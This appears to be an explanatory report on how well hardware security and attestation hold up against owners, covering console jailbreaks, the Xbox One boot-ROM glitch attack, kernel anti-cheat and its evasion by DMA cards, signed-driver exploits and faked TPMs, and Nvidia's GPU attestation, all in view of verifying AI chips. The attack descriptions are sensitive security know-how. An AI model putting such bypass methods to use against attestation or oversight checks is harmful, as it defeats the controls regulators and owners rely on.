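Separately, Notebookcheck reports that someone posted the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys online on 31 December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* says the keys could let hackers decrypt and study the bootloader, but wouldn't jailbreak a console by themselves. They seem much less damaging than the PlayStation 3's signing key, which let anyone produce software that the console would accept. Sony can change the keys only by putting new chips in future consoles, so people could keep using them to look for flaws in today's bootloader. Both reports rely on the same blog, The Cybersec Guru, so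 they don't independently confirm the leak. The 2021 claim about firmware keys that Schneier wrote about is separate from this leak and came from fail0verflow, the group that had exposed the PlayStation 3's signing mistake.

### The Switch 2 in 2026

Nintendo launched the Switch 2 in June 2025, and the first public jailbreak appeared on 22 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, says that a hacker called pepsipu made it using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and a spare original Switch. The jailbreak used only software flaws and relied on the app SmileBASIC. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, says that Nintendo appeared to have withdrawn the app from sale by the next day.

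Within four days hackers were copying games from the console. On 10 November, less than three weeks after the jailbreak appeared, Nintendo fixed the operating system flaw with an update. It had never been able to fix the original Switch's flaw that way, because that flaw was in the boot ROM.

The update didn't help with consoles whose owners had already jailbroken them and refused to install it. On 25 November GamesRadar+ reported an early tool that lets those consoles run copied games, though it supports few games so far and can permanently disable a console. Anthropic's Claude had contributed heavily to the code, and GamesRadar+ says that AI is greatly speeding up work on console security. If so, similar mistakes in new chips may stay hidden for less time than the four years the PlayStation 3's signing key lasted, or the eight for Apple's boot ROMs.

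## Why the Xbox One held for twelve years and what broke it

The Xbox One outlasted all of those consoles and iPhones. Microsoft released it in November 2013, and nobody publicly defeated its boot ROM until March 2026, about five years after Microsoft stopped making it. It is the best evidence from a consumer device that hardware can stay secure against its owner, though how much it proves depends on how many people were seriously trying to break it.

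### What Microsoft assumed about its customers

According to Microsoft's profile, Tony Chen led the development of the console's security from 2011 to 2013, working with the chip maker AMD. He explained the design at a conference in Redmond in October 2019. The firmware company 3mdeb attended, and its *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) says the design started from the assumption that the console's owner is the attacker, who may want to pirate games or cheat online.

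Microsoft trusted only the main chip, whose circuits are so small (28 nanometres) that altering them would cost far more than any pirate could save. An owner could swap any other part for a device that imitates it, so Microsoft treated all data from the flash memory, hard drive, disc drive and main memory as suspect. It also assumed that attackers had wires on every pin of the chip.

Chen said the goal was to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. Microsoft did not try to defend against attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the equipment that chip makers use to analyse their own products. This is sensible for a console, since someone who expects to pirate ten games will not pay more than $600 to do so. But the target is based on what each owner pays, and a modchip seller can spread the cost of research over many customers. If the research cost $400,000 (an invented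 figure) and 10,000 people bought the modchip, it would add only $40 to the price. The $600 target would also be far too low for an AI chip worth $30,000.

### How the parts fit together

The main chip contains a small security processor, which starts before the rest of the console and begins the secure boot from its own boot ROM. Much of the design addresses weaknesses that hackers had exploited in earlier Xboxes.

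Huang had read the first Xbox's secret key from the wires between two chips. On the Xbox One, the processor decrypts a game, then re-encrypts it with a different key before putting it in main memory, so anyone tapping those wires would see only encrypted data. Each key is available only at the boot stage that needs it. One global key, for example, is accessible only to the boot ROM, so a hacker who takes over the operating system can't read it.

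The keys also change with the software. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of the talk that announced the 2026 attack, says exploiting one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run future updates and games. Fuses stop owners from reinstalling old firmware, and registers like those in a TPM record a hash of each boot stage.

On the first Xbox, a flaw in one game let hackers take over the whole machine. The Xbox One runs games and apps in separate virtual machines, which are walled-off environments that behave like separate computers. A flaw in a game or app should therefore expose only the virtual machine it runs in. A host system and a hypervisor control both virtual machines. Microsoft ships the operating system in sealed files that updates replace in full, and restarting the console returns it to approved software.

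Online play depends on attestation. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* explains that the console proves to Microsoft's servers that it is genuine and in a secure state, and shows whether it has the latest update. Microsoft could therefore fix a flaw in almost any program and bar owners who refused the fix from online play. It could not fix the boot ROM this way. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, Chen called a bug there the only software mistake from which Microsoft couldn't recover.

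### The 2024 exploit

In July 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the virtual machine that runs apps. It worked on three versions of the system software for the Xbox One and its successors, the Series X and S. Owners started it from an app called Game Script. Microsoft fixed the flaw, withdrew the app from its store and blocked existing copies, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

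The exploit gave owners full control of the apps' virtual machine but nothing else. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reports one developer's explanation that it was not a jailbreak and did not allow piracy. Microsoft already let owners run home-made software in the same environment through its developer mode. Brandt later wrote in crtasm's thread that the pair probably wouldn't call it a proper hack either, because the host system had not been compromised.

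Microsoft did less well at keeping game files secret. That same summer Xbox One Research, a group of hobbyists, released a way to copy decrypted games off the console. It used a flaw in *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to run code in the games' virtual machine, where that code could read a second game's files. The group thinks Microsoft responded by allowing only one game at a time in that virtual machine. By mid-August the group had found a way around the new check.

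The copying method still needed the console to load a licence for each game. A copied game presumably would not start on another console, since that console would check its signature and licence. So Microsoft had prevented piracy on the console but not theft of the files. For an AI company that wants a chip to protect a secret model, theft would be the more serious failure.

### Two faults in one start-up

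Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, the attack on the boot ROM, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. The boot ROM has only about 19 kilobytes of code. A commenter in crtasm's thread says that Microsoft wrote it in-house, that somebody had to read it off the chip with an electron microscope, and that it contains no bugs. Without a bug to exploit, an attacker could still make the processor execute correct code incorrectly.

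Microsoft had expected glitching because it had defeated the Xbox 360. It filled the boot ROM with pauses of random length and disabled telltale status signals, so that an attacker would not know which step the processor had reached. The code also kept a running hash of the steps completed, to detect any that the processor skipped. A memory protection unit confined each part of the code to its own area of memory, so that an attacker who took over one part could do little with it.

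Gaasedelen got past these defences with two brief drops in voltage during one start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that the first makes the processor skip the step that turns on the memory protection. The second comes while the processor is copying data from the flash memory, which the owner can write to, and makes it run some of that data as code. All this happens before the processor checks a signature or derives any keys, so the attacker can decrypt and modify every program that follows.

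The RE//verse summary says Microsoft designed the boot ROM to withstand several targeted faults from a persistent attacker. The attack therefore succeeded under conditions Microsoft had planned for.

Semiconductor Engineering puts the chance of success at about 1% for each fault. Both must work in the same start-up, so the combined chance is about 1 in 10,000. Finding the right timing beforehand took millions of trials. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* relays a much lower estimate, one in a million. That is hard to reconcile with The CyberSec Guru's report that the attack works within one to 30 minutes. Making 10,000 attempts in 30 minutes requires five to six a second, and at that rate a million attempts would take about 50 hours.

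The second fault made the attack about a hundred times slower, but that hardly matters when a machine makes the attempts unattended and a failed one only restarts the console. If each failed attempt instead had a one in a thousand chance of permanently disabling the console, an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would work on only about one console in eleven and ruin the others. But a faulty power supply can look like an attack, so some honest owners would lose their consoles too.

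### What the attack costs and which consoles it reaches

According to The CyberSec Guru, Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. That start date puts the work at about two years. He wore out several flash chips and needed purpose-built instruments to follow what the processor was doing. He also used AI extensively to write software imitations of the boot ROM so he could try attacks without a console.

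Repeating the attack is much easier. According to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release*, an owner has to solder a cheap microcontroller to the circuit board and remove some capacitors. Each console has to be modified separately, but the parts cost far less than Chen's $600, and the work is no harder than the glitching attack on AMD's firmware TPMs. However, the attack on AMD's processors needed only one fault, while the attack on the Xbox One needed two, and finding the settings took millions of trials. Microsoft's extra defences thus seem to have made the attack much harder to develop but only slightly harder to repeat on each further console.

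Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* says that the attack also makes it possible to decrypt games and firmware. One hacked console may be enough to do this.

No update can repair the consoles. Microsoft still has some recourse online, because its servers can identify a console as the 2013 model even if the hacked software falsifies everything else it reports.

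Gaasedelen demonstrated the attack only on that model. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had turned on circuits that detect sudden drops in voltage. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists protection against glitching among the Xbox One X's features. Later chips also split the security work between two processors. Gaasedelen suspects that a well-timed fault could defeat the detection circuits too, but has no plans to try. So the later models have survived partly because the only person known to have broken the first model has not attacked them.

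Press reports in March raised the possibility of a modchip that would automate the attack, though TechSpot called this speculation. A commenter in the Hacker News thread thought a modchip was unlikely because it would work only on the oldest consoles and selling it would break US law. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, October 2026) described hackers as concentrating on the PlayStation 5 and treated an Xbox jailbreak as something for the future.

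### Good design or too little to gain

Many people doubt that the design alone explains why the Xbox One held for twelve years, because its owners had unusually little reason to break it. Anyone who wanted to run emulators of old consoles or other homemade software could use developer mode, which Kotaku dates to 2016. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, gives the price of developer mode as $19. Pirates could turn to the PC, which had most of the console's games, often in better versions. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so a hacker looking for an audience would have started there.

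Allowing home-made software on a console gives hobbyists less reason to attack it. Hobbyists who want to run Linux often have more skill than people who want free games, and pirates benefit from whatever the hobbyists find. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* suggests that this had already helped Sony with the PlayStation 2. Sony officially supported Linux on it, so open-source programmers left it alone and attacked the first Xbox instead. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread remembers a Microsoft developer saying that the company intended developer mode to deter attacks in this way.

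Developer mode, however, can't explain why the console held for at least its first two years, because the mode did not exist yet. Weak motive is also hard to reconcile with somebody reading the boot ROM under an electron microscope. The 2024 exploit is also good evidence for the strength of the design, because the host system held even though the exploit's developers had complete control of one virtual machine and an obvious interest in going further.

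People usually compare the Xbox One with the PlayStation 4, which went on sale in the same month. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) said that neither console had been cracked for piracy or cheating in almost six years, but Kotaku says that people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken by 2016. Even if Kotaku is right, the comparison shows little about why the Xbox One held longer. The PlayStation 4 had different security, twice as many owners and more games that people couldn't get on a PC, and any of these could account for the earlier break.

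The two explanations also depend on each other. Needing a lot of work up front deters people only if the reward is modest. Two years of skilled work was too much for a console whose games were already on PC, but a modchip seller might have gladly paid for it if millions of customers had been waiting. Gaasedelen gave repair and preservation as his purpose, and wanted neither customers nor free games. His two years of work are a better measure of the design's strength than the twelve years that passed before anyone published a break. Still, a team might have needed less time, and one person working in 2014, without Chen's talk or AI tools, might have needed more.

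Records of failed attempts would help separate the explanations. The design deserves most of the credit if several capable groups each spent years on the Xbox One and gave up, but not if almost nobody tried. Hackers rarely publish their failures, but Microsoft must know how many flaws outsiders reported and what its own testers found. A direct experiment would be to pay equally skilled teams to attack the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 for the same number of hours.

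Cases in which the motive changed but the design stayed the same would also help. Barr says that efforts to jailbreak the PlayStation 5 surged after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028, and the Relapse jailbreak followed. This fits the motive explanation, but Barr doesn't measure the effort, and AI tools were improving at the same time. In the later Xbox One models, the design changed while the motive stayed much the same, because they have the same games and developer mode as the 2013 model but stronger protection against glitching. If someone of similar skill spent two years on one of them and failed, it would be hard to blame a lack of motive.

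## What kernel anti-cheat has achieved against paying cheaters

Microsoft decided what could run on an Xbox One, but a PC game's developer controls only its own program, and players can install anything alongside it, including cheats. The main cheats in online shooters are wallhacks, which show opponents through walls, and aimbots, which aim the player's gun. Websites sell both by subscription, so PC games show how well checks on an owner's machine work when thousands of owners pay to get past them.

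Since the 2021 news story that CNAS cited, the publishers of several major shooters have told players to turn on TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot (the PC's form of secure boot), and some have published figures on the results.

### Why anti-cheat moved into the kernel

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where each has its own memory and needs permission to read another's. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has far fewer restrictions, and so do drivers, the programs that operate a PC's hardware. An anti-cheat program in user mode relies on the kernel for information about which other programs are running and whether any of them has opened the game's memory, and a cheat that has got into the kernel can change that information.

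Publishers therefore moved much of their anti-cheat into their own kernel drivers. Riot uses Vanguard for *Valorant*, Activision uses Ricochet for *Call of Duty*, and EA uses Javelin for *Battlefield 6*. These drivers can block other programs from the game's memory and can search for code that doesn't belong to any driver Windows loaded. They can also collect serial numbers from the PC's parts, so the publisher can recognise the machine if a banned player returns.

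Windows normally loads a driver only if Microsoft has signed it. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives publishers an advantage, because Microsoft signs their drivers but not the cheats. Cheat sellers also can't expect customers to install a modified Windows. If Windows enforced its rules perfectly and the games were well written, kernel anti-cheat should stop software cheats. Yet the researchers found cheats on sale for all 11 games they studied.

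Most anti-cheat drivers start with the game, so a cheat that starts earlier has time to hide. Riot designed Vanguard to start with Windows and keep running when nobody is playing.

### How cheats get around the driver

One way into the kernel is to install a genuine Microsoft-signed driver with a known flaw, then use the flaw to load the cheat. Ransomware attackers have used the same technique to disable security software, according to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*. Publishers keep blocklists of flawed drivers, so cheat makers look for ones that aren't listed.

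Other cheats run in a hypervisor, underneath Windows, where they can read the game's memory without appearing among Windows' programs or drivers. Anti-cheat drivers look for hypervisors by repeatedly timing instructions that make the processor hand control to a hypervisor if one is running. The extra time this takes can reveal the hypervisor.

According to Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot, the most effective and expensive cheats have used direct memory access (DMA) for years. The player plugs in a card that reads the PC's memory without involving the processor or Windows. The card usually sends the data to a second computer, which works out and displays the opponents' positions, so the anti-cheat driver has no cheat program to find on the gaming PC. The main defence is the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach.

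### What the TPM and Secure Boot add

A cheat that loads before Windows should either fail Secure Boot's signature check or leave a trace in the TPM's record of the boot. Neither feature stops a player from exploiting a flawed driver after Windows has started. To guard against this, Microsoft offers virtualisation-based security, which uses Windows' own hypervisor to isolate the most sensitive parts of the system. This also makes it harder for a cheat to install its own hypervisor.

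The TPM can also make bans more expensive to escape. A banned player can open a new account, and programs called spoofers can change the serial numbers that an anti-cheat driver reads, but a TPM's certified endorsement key is much harder to fake. If a publisher bans the key, the cheater needs another TPM, which on most current PCs means a new processor or motherboard. The Trusted Computing Group promotes this use, and Activision says the TPM makes spoofing harder, but neither says how many players have received a TPM ban.

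These benefits depend on a remote server checking the TPM, because a cheat can fake the result if the game relies only on Windows to report whether the TPM is on.

### From Valorant to Black Ops 7

Riot announced its requirement for *Valorant* on Windows 11 in 2021. EA followed in August 2025 with the *Battlefield 6* beta, which required both TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, according to GamingBolt's *Battlefield 6’s Anti-Cheat System Blocked 330,000 Attempts at Cheating in Open Beta*. But EA let in some PCs whose TPMs did not work properly, and did not enforce the rule strictly until 28 August 2026. It still wasn't enforcing the game's requirement for virtualisation-based security.

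Activision required TPM and Secure Boot for the beta of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in October 2025. When the game came out on 14 November, Activision added remote attestation, in which Microsoft's Azure servers check the PC's settings. In December it extended the TPM and Secure Boot requirement to *Warzone*, its free game. In February 2026 it introduced a stronger cloud check that runs before Ranked Play matches.

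Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) told players they could not play without the two features. But in June 2026 Activision said it would put players who failed attestation into separate matchmaking pools, so failing apparently did not always keep players out. This might be a sensible compromise, because honest players with faulty hardware can still play, and most cheaters in the separate pool would face other players who had failed.

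Activision's claim that remote checking stops cheaters from bypassing or spoofing the protections is too strong. An owner who resets a TPM with a cable can make it sign a false record of the boot. Microsoft also disclosed a spoofing vulnerability in its Azure Attestation service in 2026, though there is no sign that cheaters used it.

### The motherboard flaw

In 2025 Riot found that an important protection against DMA cheats was failing on many motherboards. The feature, Pre-Boot DMA Protection, is supposed to turn on the IOMMU before Windows starts. On the affected boards, the firmware reported the feature as active even though it had failed to set up the IOMMU properly. This gave a DMA card a few seconds to write code into memory and hide it before Vanguard started. Secure Boot didn't prevent this, because it checks programs as they load and doesn't stop a device from altering memory afterwards.

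ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock all published advisories. The flaw affected Gigabyte boards for three generations of Intel chipset and several AMD ones, according to *GIGABYTE|Motherboard* from TWCERT/CC, Taiwan's computer emergency response team. TWCERT/CC rated the flaw 6.8 out of 10, or medium severity, partly because exploiting it requires physical access, which a cheater already has.

The CERT Coordination Center's records show that ASRock and ASUS learned of the flaw on 14 August 2025, about four months before the public did. The manufacturers could fix it with firmware updates, but owners had to install them. Riot began blocking some players from *Valorant* until they updated, choosing accounts or machines with suspicious behaviour or settings. It was also considering the same requirement for everyone in the top ranks. Al-Sharifi says the fix neutralised "an entire class of previously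 untouchable cheats", but doesn't say how many people had used them or how many stopped.

An AI chip's firmware could mislead a regulator in the same way.

### EA's figures for Battlefield 6

EA publishes the most detailed results. Its main measure is the match infection rate, the share of matches affected by at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. In the open beta of *Battlefield 6*, the share of fair matches rose from 93.1% at the start to nearly 98% at the end. The infection rate averaged about 2% in the week after the game's release in October 2025, according to community manager EA_Leeuw.

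The table gives EA's figures for six later months. The most recent are from *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026).

| Month | Infection rate on first day | Infection rate on last day | Cheating attempts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 2.53% | 3.09% | 580,389 |
| January 2026 | 2.38% | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| April 2026 | 2.39% | 4.68% | 168,568 |
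| May 2026 | 4.81% | 5.09% | 218,695 |
| June 2026 | 5.52% | 6.59% | 226,592 |
| September 2026 (new definition) | 3.51% | 3.41% | 439,945 |

At September's rate, a player would have about a 29% chance of meeting at least one cheater in ten matches, if cheaters were spread evenly.

The number of blocked attempts is a poor measure of success, because one person may make many attempts and EA can't count the ones it doesn't detect. Between December and April, the monthly count fell by 71% while the infection rate rose. EA prefers the infection rate to ban counts because a ban may come after the cheater has spoiled a match.

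But the infection rate has problems too. EA's post on January's figures, *Battlefield 6* (2026), explains that the rate can rise because EA has become better at finding cheats. That month EA learned to detect six more "stealth" cheats, which players use subtly enough to avoid being reported. EA also revises old figures as it learns more, and cut the rate for 31 December from 3.09% to 2.28%. In August 2026 it changed how it defines the rate after finding that players were often reporting skilled opponents, especially those in vehicles. The figures also appear to cover the whole game, so matches between console players, who cheat less, probably lower the rate.

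Another of EA's figures suggests that the rate may miss many cheaters. EA says 98.76% of players meet the requirements it enforces, and that most of the other 1.24% (so at least 0.62% of players) fake compliance or have some link to bots or cheating. If these players were spread evenly across matches of 32 people, about 18% of matches would include at least one, but the monthly figures never reach 7%. Some of these players presumably run bots in matches of their own or don't cheat every time, which could explain part of the gap.

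### Faking a TPM

The best evidence of what the TPM requirement achieved comes from May 2026. On 12 May, as ranked matches began, EA turned on several features it had been holding back. The infection rate fell from 5.61% on 11 May to 3.14% on 19 May. EA then saw most cheat developers switch to faking compliance, for example by imitating a compliant TPM in software. By the end of the month the rate was back up to 5.09%, so about four-fifths of the improvement had disappeared in 12 days.

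The cheat developers got around the TPM requirement without having to break a TPM. EA had allowed exceptions for owners of certain motherboards on which the manufacturer hadn't implemented the TPM properly, and a fake TPM could presumably pass as a faulty real one. EA knew about the technique but delayed closing the loophole while manufacturers fixed their boards and players updated them. EA acknowledged that the delay let the infection rate climb.

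EA expected strict enforcement to help considerably, but the match infection rate didn't fall noticeably after enforcement began on 28 August. The rate had reached its lowest point for the month, 2.89%, three days earlier, and it ended August at 3.24% (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*). It stayed between 3.27% and 3.64% throughout September.

This doesn't prove that enforcement failed. EA had been warning affected players for weeks, so some cheaters may have left or changed methods early. The new season that began around the same time may also have attracted others. EA credited extra detection methods with keeping the rate stable in September.

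### Activision's figures for Call of Duty

Activision's results mostly come from short tests. In the first two days of early access to the *Black Ops 7* beta, Activision stopped 97% of cheaters within 30 minutes, according to Pure Xbox's *Activision Lays Into Black Ops 7 Hackers* (2025). The share of matches without cheaters rose from 97.5% on the first day to 98.8% on the fifth, according to figures quoted by Windows Central. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) puts the median time to detection at under three matches.

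The 97% and the median can only include cheaters whom Activision caught. Suppose 1,000 people cheat and the company catches 500, 485 of them within half an hour. It could truthfully report that it stopped 97% of known cheaters within 30 minutes, even though half of all cheaters were still playing. The share of clean matches has the same weakness. Cheat sellers may also hold back their best products during a beta to avoid exposing them before the full release.

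Ban totals are an even weaker measure of how much cheating remains. GamesRadar+ reported that Activision had banned over 263,000 *Call of Duty* cheaters in part of a year. Without knowing how many people cheated, it is impossible to tell whether that was most of them or a small fraction. The total may also count the same person several times if they kept returning with new accounts.

One of Activision's figures does measure a change in behaviour. Activision temporarily banned players for using devices that alter a controller's signals, for example to steady their aim, and nearly two-thirds of them did not use the devices when they came back to *Black Ops 7*. Others may have stopped playing, and those who returned may have found another way to cheat. The TPM has little to do with this result, because such devices don't change what the PC boots.

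Activision also analyses how players aim and move, and takes legal action against cheat sellers. *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters* (Parreno, 2026) reports that by late August 2026 the company had taken action against 375 resellers, and 30 sellers had closed. Because so many measures operate at once, the overall figures can't show how much attestation contributed.

### Do better defences make cheats more expensive?

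Collins and colleagues avoided relying on publishers by studying the cheat market. They examined 80 websites, mostly hosted in Europe and North America, that sold cheats for $10 to $240 a month. They estimated that 30,000 to 174,000 people bought cheats each month, based on the sites' traffic in late 2023 and the assumption that between 0.7% and 4% of visits led to a sale. Those sales would bring in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

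The estimates may be too low, as they leave out Asian sites, private forums and free cheats. Court records also show that one seller, Veteran Cheats, sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while the researchers' method gave a highest estimate of 3,699.

The researchers measured the defences of 11 shooters between September and December 2023 by running 14 tests on each, such as trying to alter the game's files, insert code into the running game or load an unsigned driver. They ranked the games by what each anti-cheat detected and how severely it responded. They then compared the ranking with average cheat prices on 21 sites and with how often sellers listed their cheats as working, which they tracked for 153 cheats on nine sites over 37 days.

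| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Strength (1 is strongest) | Cheats followed | Average time working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 29 | 70% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 9 | 88% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 4 | 16 | 83% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 5 | 17 | 83% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 10 | 74% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 7 | 25 | 77% |
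| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 15 | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 9= | 11 | 86% |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 9= | 1 | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | User mode | 11 | 3 | 98% |

Cheats cost more for games with stronger anti-cheat, with a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match. A game's popularity was almost unrelated to the price of its cheats. Cheats also worked less often in games with stronger anti-cheat, with a correlation of −0.765.

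These numbers are uncertain because they cover only 11 games. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.81 to 0.99 for price and −0.31 to −0.94 for working time. The link with price is clearly strong, but the link with working time could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

Cheats for the best-defended games were both less reliable and more expensive. Customers normally pay less for a product that often stops working, so the higher prices suggest that these cheats cost more to develop and maintain. The correlation doesn't prove that better anti-cheat raised the prices, since people might pay more to cheat in some games than in others.

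The strength of an anti-cheat system depends on more than kernel access. *Overwatch 2* ranked above *Apex Legends* and *Warzone* without a kernel driver, partly because it banned cheaters for smaller offences and required a new phone number for each account. Ricochet, which protects *Warzone*, had a driver but detected none of the researchers' kernel-level tests and did not ban players' hardware. The researchers ran these tests two years before *Black Ops 7*, so Ricochet may have improved a good deal since.

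Even against *Valorant*'s defences, at least one of the 17 cheats worked for the entire 37 days, if the sellers' own status pages were accurate. The researchers didn't measure how many people higher prices deterred from cheating, which matters more to other players than how much the remaining cheaters pay.

The study's data also predate EA's and Activision's TPM requirements and exclude cheats that need special hardware. The correlation is therefore evidence that anti-cheat software can raise an attacker's costs, but it provides little evidence about attestation. Repeating the study today, with DMA cards included, would show whether the TPM requirements raised prices further or just moved customers to hardware cheats.

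More recent work doesn't answer that question. *Watching the Watchers* (2025), a Black Hat slide deck, estimates that top sites make about $5 million a year, but most of its traffic and price figures match those Collins and colleagues collected in 2023. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) reviews existing defences and contains no new market data.

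Intorqa, a game-security company, gives a much larger estimate. It values the global cheat economy at $8.5 billion, including $3.5 billion for cheat subscriptions, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026). The rest covers services such as spoofers and paying someone to raise an account's rank. The subscription figure is 48 times Collins and colleagues' highest estimate. Intorqa's figure covers the whole world, but the company also has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. Activision has since repeated the $8.5 billion figure, according to CriticalPixel's *Activision Cites $8.5B Cheat Economy in Ricochet Post* (2026).

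### What honest players pay

Many honest players did not meet the requirements at first. At the start of the *Battlefield 6* beta, 62.5% of players had Secure Boot turned on. By the end of the beta 92.5% did, and about a month after the game's release only 1.5% of PC players still couldn't activate it. These percentages exclude people who never bought the game because their PC was too old.

Some PCs fail attestation even with all the right settings. Activision traced some failures to faulty versions of AMD's TPM software and said that some motherboard manufacturers had not yet released a fix. In June 2026, a *Call of Duty* player with a new enough Intel processor reported failing because Intel's server had no certificate for the processor's endorsement key (lag_of_duty (2026), in *Intel PTT EK certificate service returns 404 "Certificate not found"*), a fault players can't fix themselves.

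Linux users can't play many of these games at all. They can build their own kernels, so a publisher can't rely on Microsoft's signatures to tell whether a system has been modified for cheating. GrapheneOS users are in a similar position when their banks accept only Google's verdicts. Publishers have little financial reason to support Linux, since about 97% of people on Steam, the largest PC game store, used Windows in 2023. But Gerke reports in *Windows verliert Alleinstellungsmerkmal* that EA is looking into anti-cheat for Linux.

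Kernel drivers also put the rest of the PC at risk. Windows usually keeps running when an ordinary program crashes, but a faulty driver can crash the whole machine. In August 2026 EA reported crashes caused by a conflict between Javelin, a test version of Windows and the processor's built-in code. A month later, TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) described reports that another Windows update was crashing games with anti-cheat.

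An attacker who finds a flaw in an anti-cheat driver may gain the driver's powers. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) compares kernel anti-cheat with rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system. It cites a 2021 exploit that used Easy Anti-Cheat to insert unsigned code into protected programs. Remote attestation adds a privacy concern because the PC reports its security state to a company's server (Sims, *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*).

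Publishers reply that cheating is worse. Riot calls its security requirements essential. EA concedes that people can bypass Secure Boot, but says this leaves signs it can detect. Both companies have tried to limit the burden on ordinary players. Riot applies its strictest checks to suspicious accounts, and EA is considering virtualisation-based security only for suspicious players, ranked matches or tournaments.

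Better hardware checks may also reduce the need for intrusive software. By October 2026, Riot was letting players with a recent version of Windows 11 run Vanguard only when needed if their PC passed six security checks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

Game companies can sometimes avoid trusting the player's PC. A wallhack works because the server sends the PC the positions of opponents the player shouldn't be able to see. Silva reports in *Call of Duty* that Activision planned to make the server withhold some of that information in *Modern Warfare 4*. A cheat can't reveal a position the PC never received, whether the cheat runs in the kernel, in a hypervisor or on a DMA card. An aimbot would still work, because the PC must still receive the positions of visible opponents.

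## How the security already in AI chips has stood up to attack

Unlike game publishers, who have to work with whatever PC a player owns, Nvidia designs its own data-centre GPUs and signs their firmware. Those GPUs have been able to attest since the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), through a feature called confidential computing. Nvidia built it for customers who rent GPUs and don't want the cloud company to see their data or models, so it treats the machine's owner as a possible attacker, as rules for AI chips would.

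### What a GPU can prove

Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the GPU never reveals this key to software, firmware or the host computer. Nvidia publishes few other details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the rest from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100.

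The GPU uses secure boot, so it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It then combines the secret fused into the chip with measurements of that firmware to produce an attestation key. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root, checks with an Nvidia server whether any have been revoked, and compares up to 64 measurements in the GPU's report with values that Nvidia publishes.

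Each GPU also has its own identity certificate, so Nvidia could revoke one without affecting the others, unlike Google with a shared Android key.

The GPU's report describes its firmware and settings, not the program the customer runs. Evidence about the program comes from the server's main processor, which must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. These trusted execution environments run the customer's software in an encrypted virtual machine and sign a measurement of what the virtual machine loaded at launch. Anyone who wants to know what a GPU is computing must therefore also trust an Intel or AMD chip. The check normally happens only once, at start-up.

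A GPU works normally with confidential computing turned off, so a regulator would have to require it and treat a missing attestation report as a violation.

### How many GPUs it covers and what it costs

Early versions protected only one GPU at a time, which is little use for training a large model. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-GPU support for both Hopper and Blackwell, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a version for the newer Rubin generation that protects a whole rack. NVIDIA announced the Rubin system in January 2026, and VentureBeat calls it the first of its kind.

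| Generation | Most GPUs in one protected group | Encrypted links between GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 | Yes |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72, with 36 main processors | Yes |

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still contain 12,500 separate groups of eight, or about 1,400 groups of 72. A regulator would need some further way to tell which groups had worked on the same training run.

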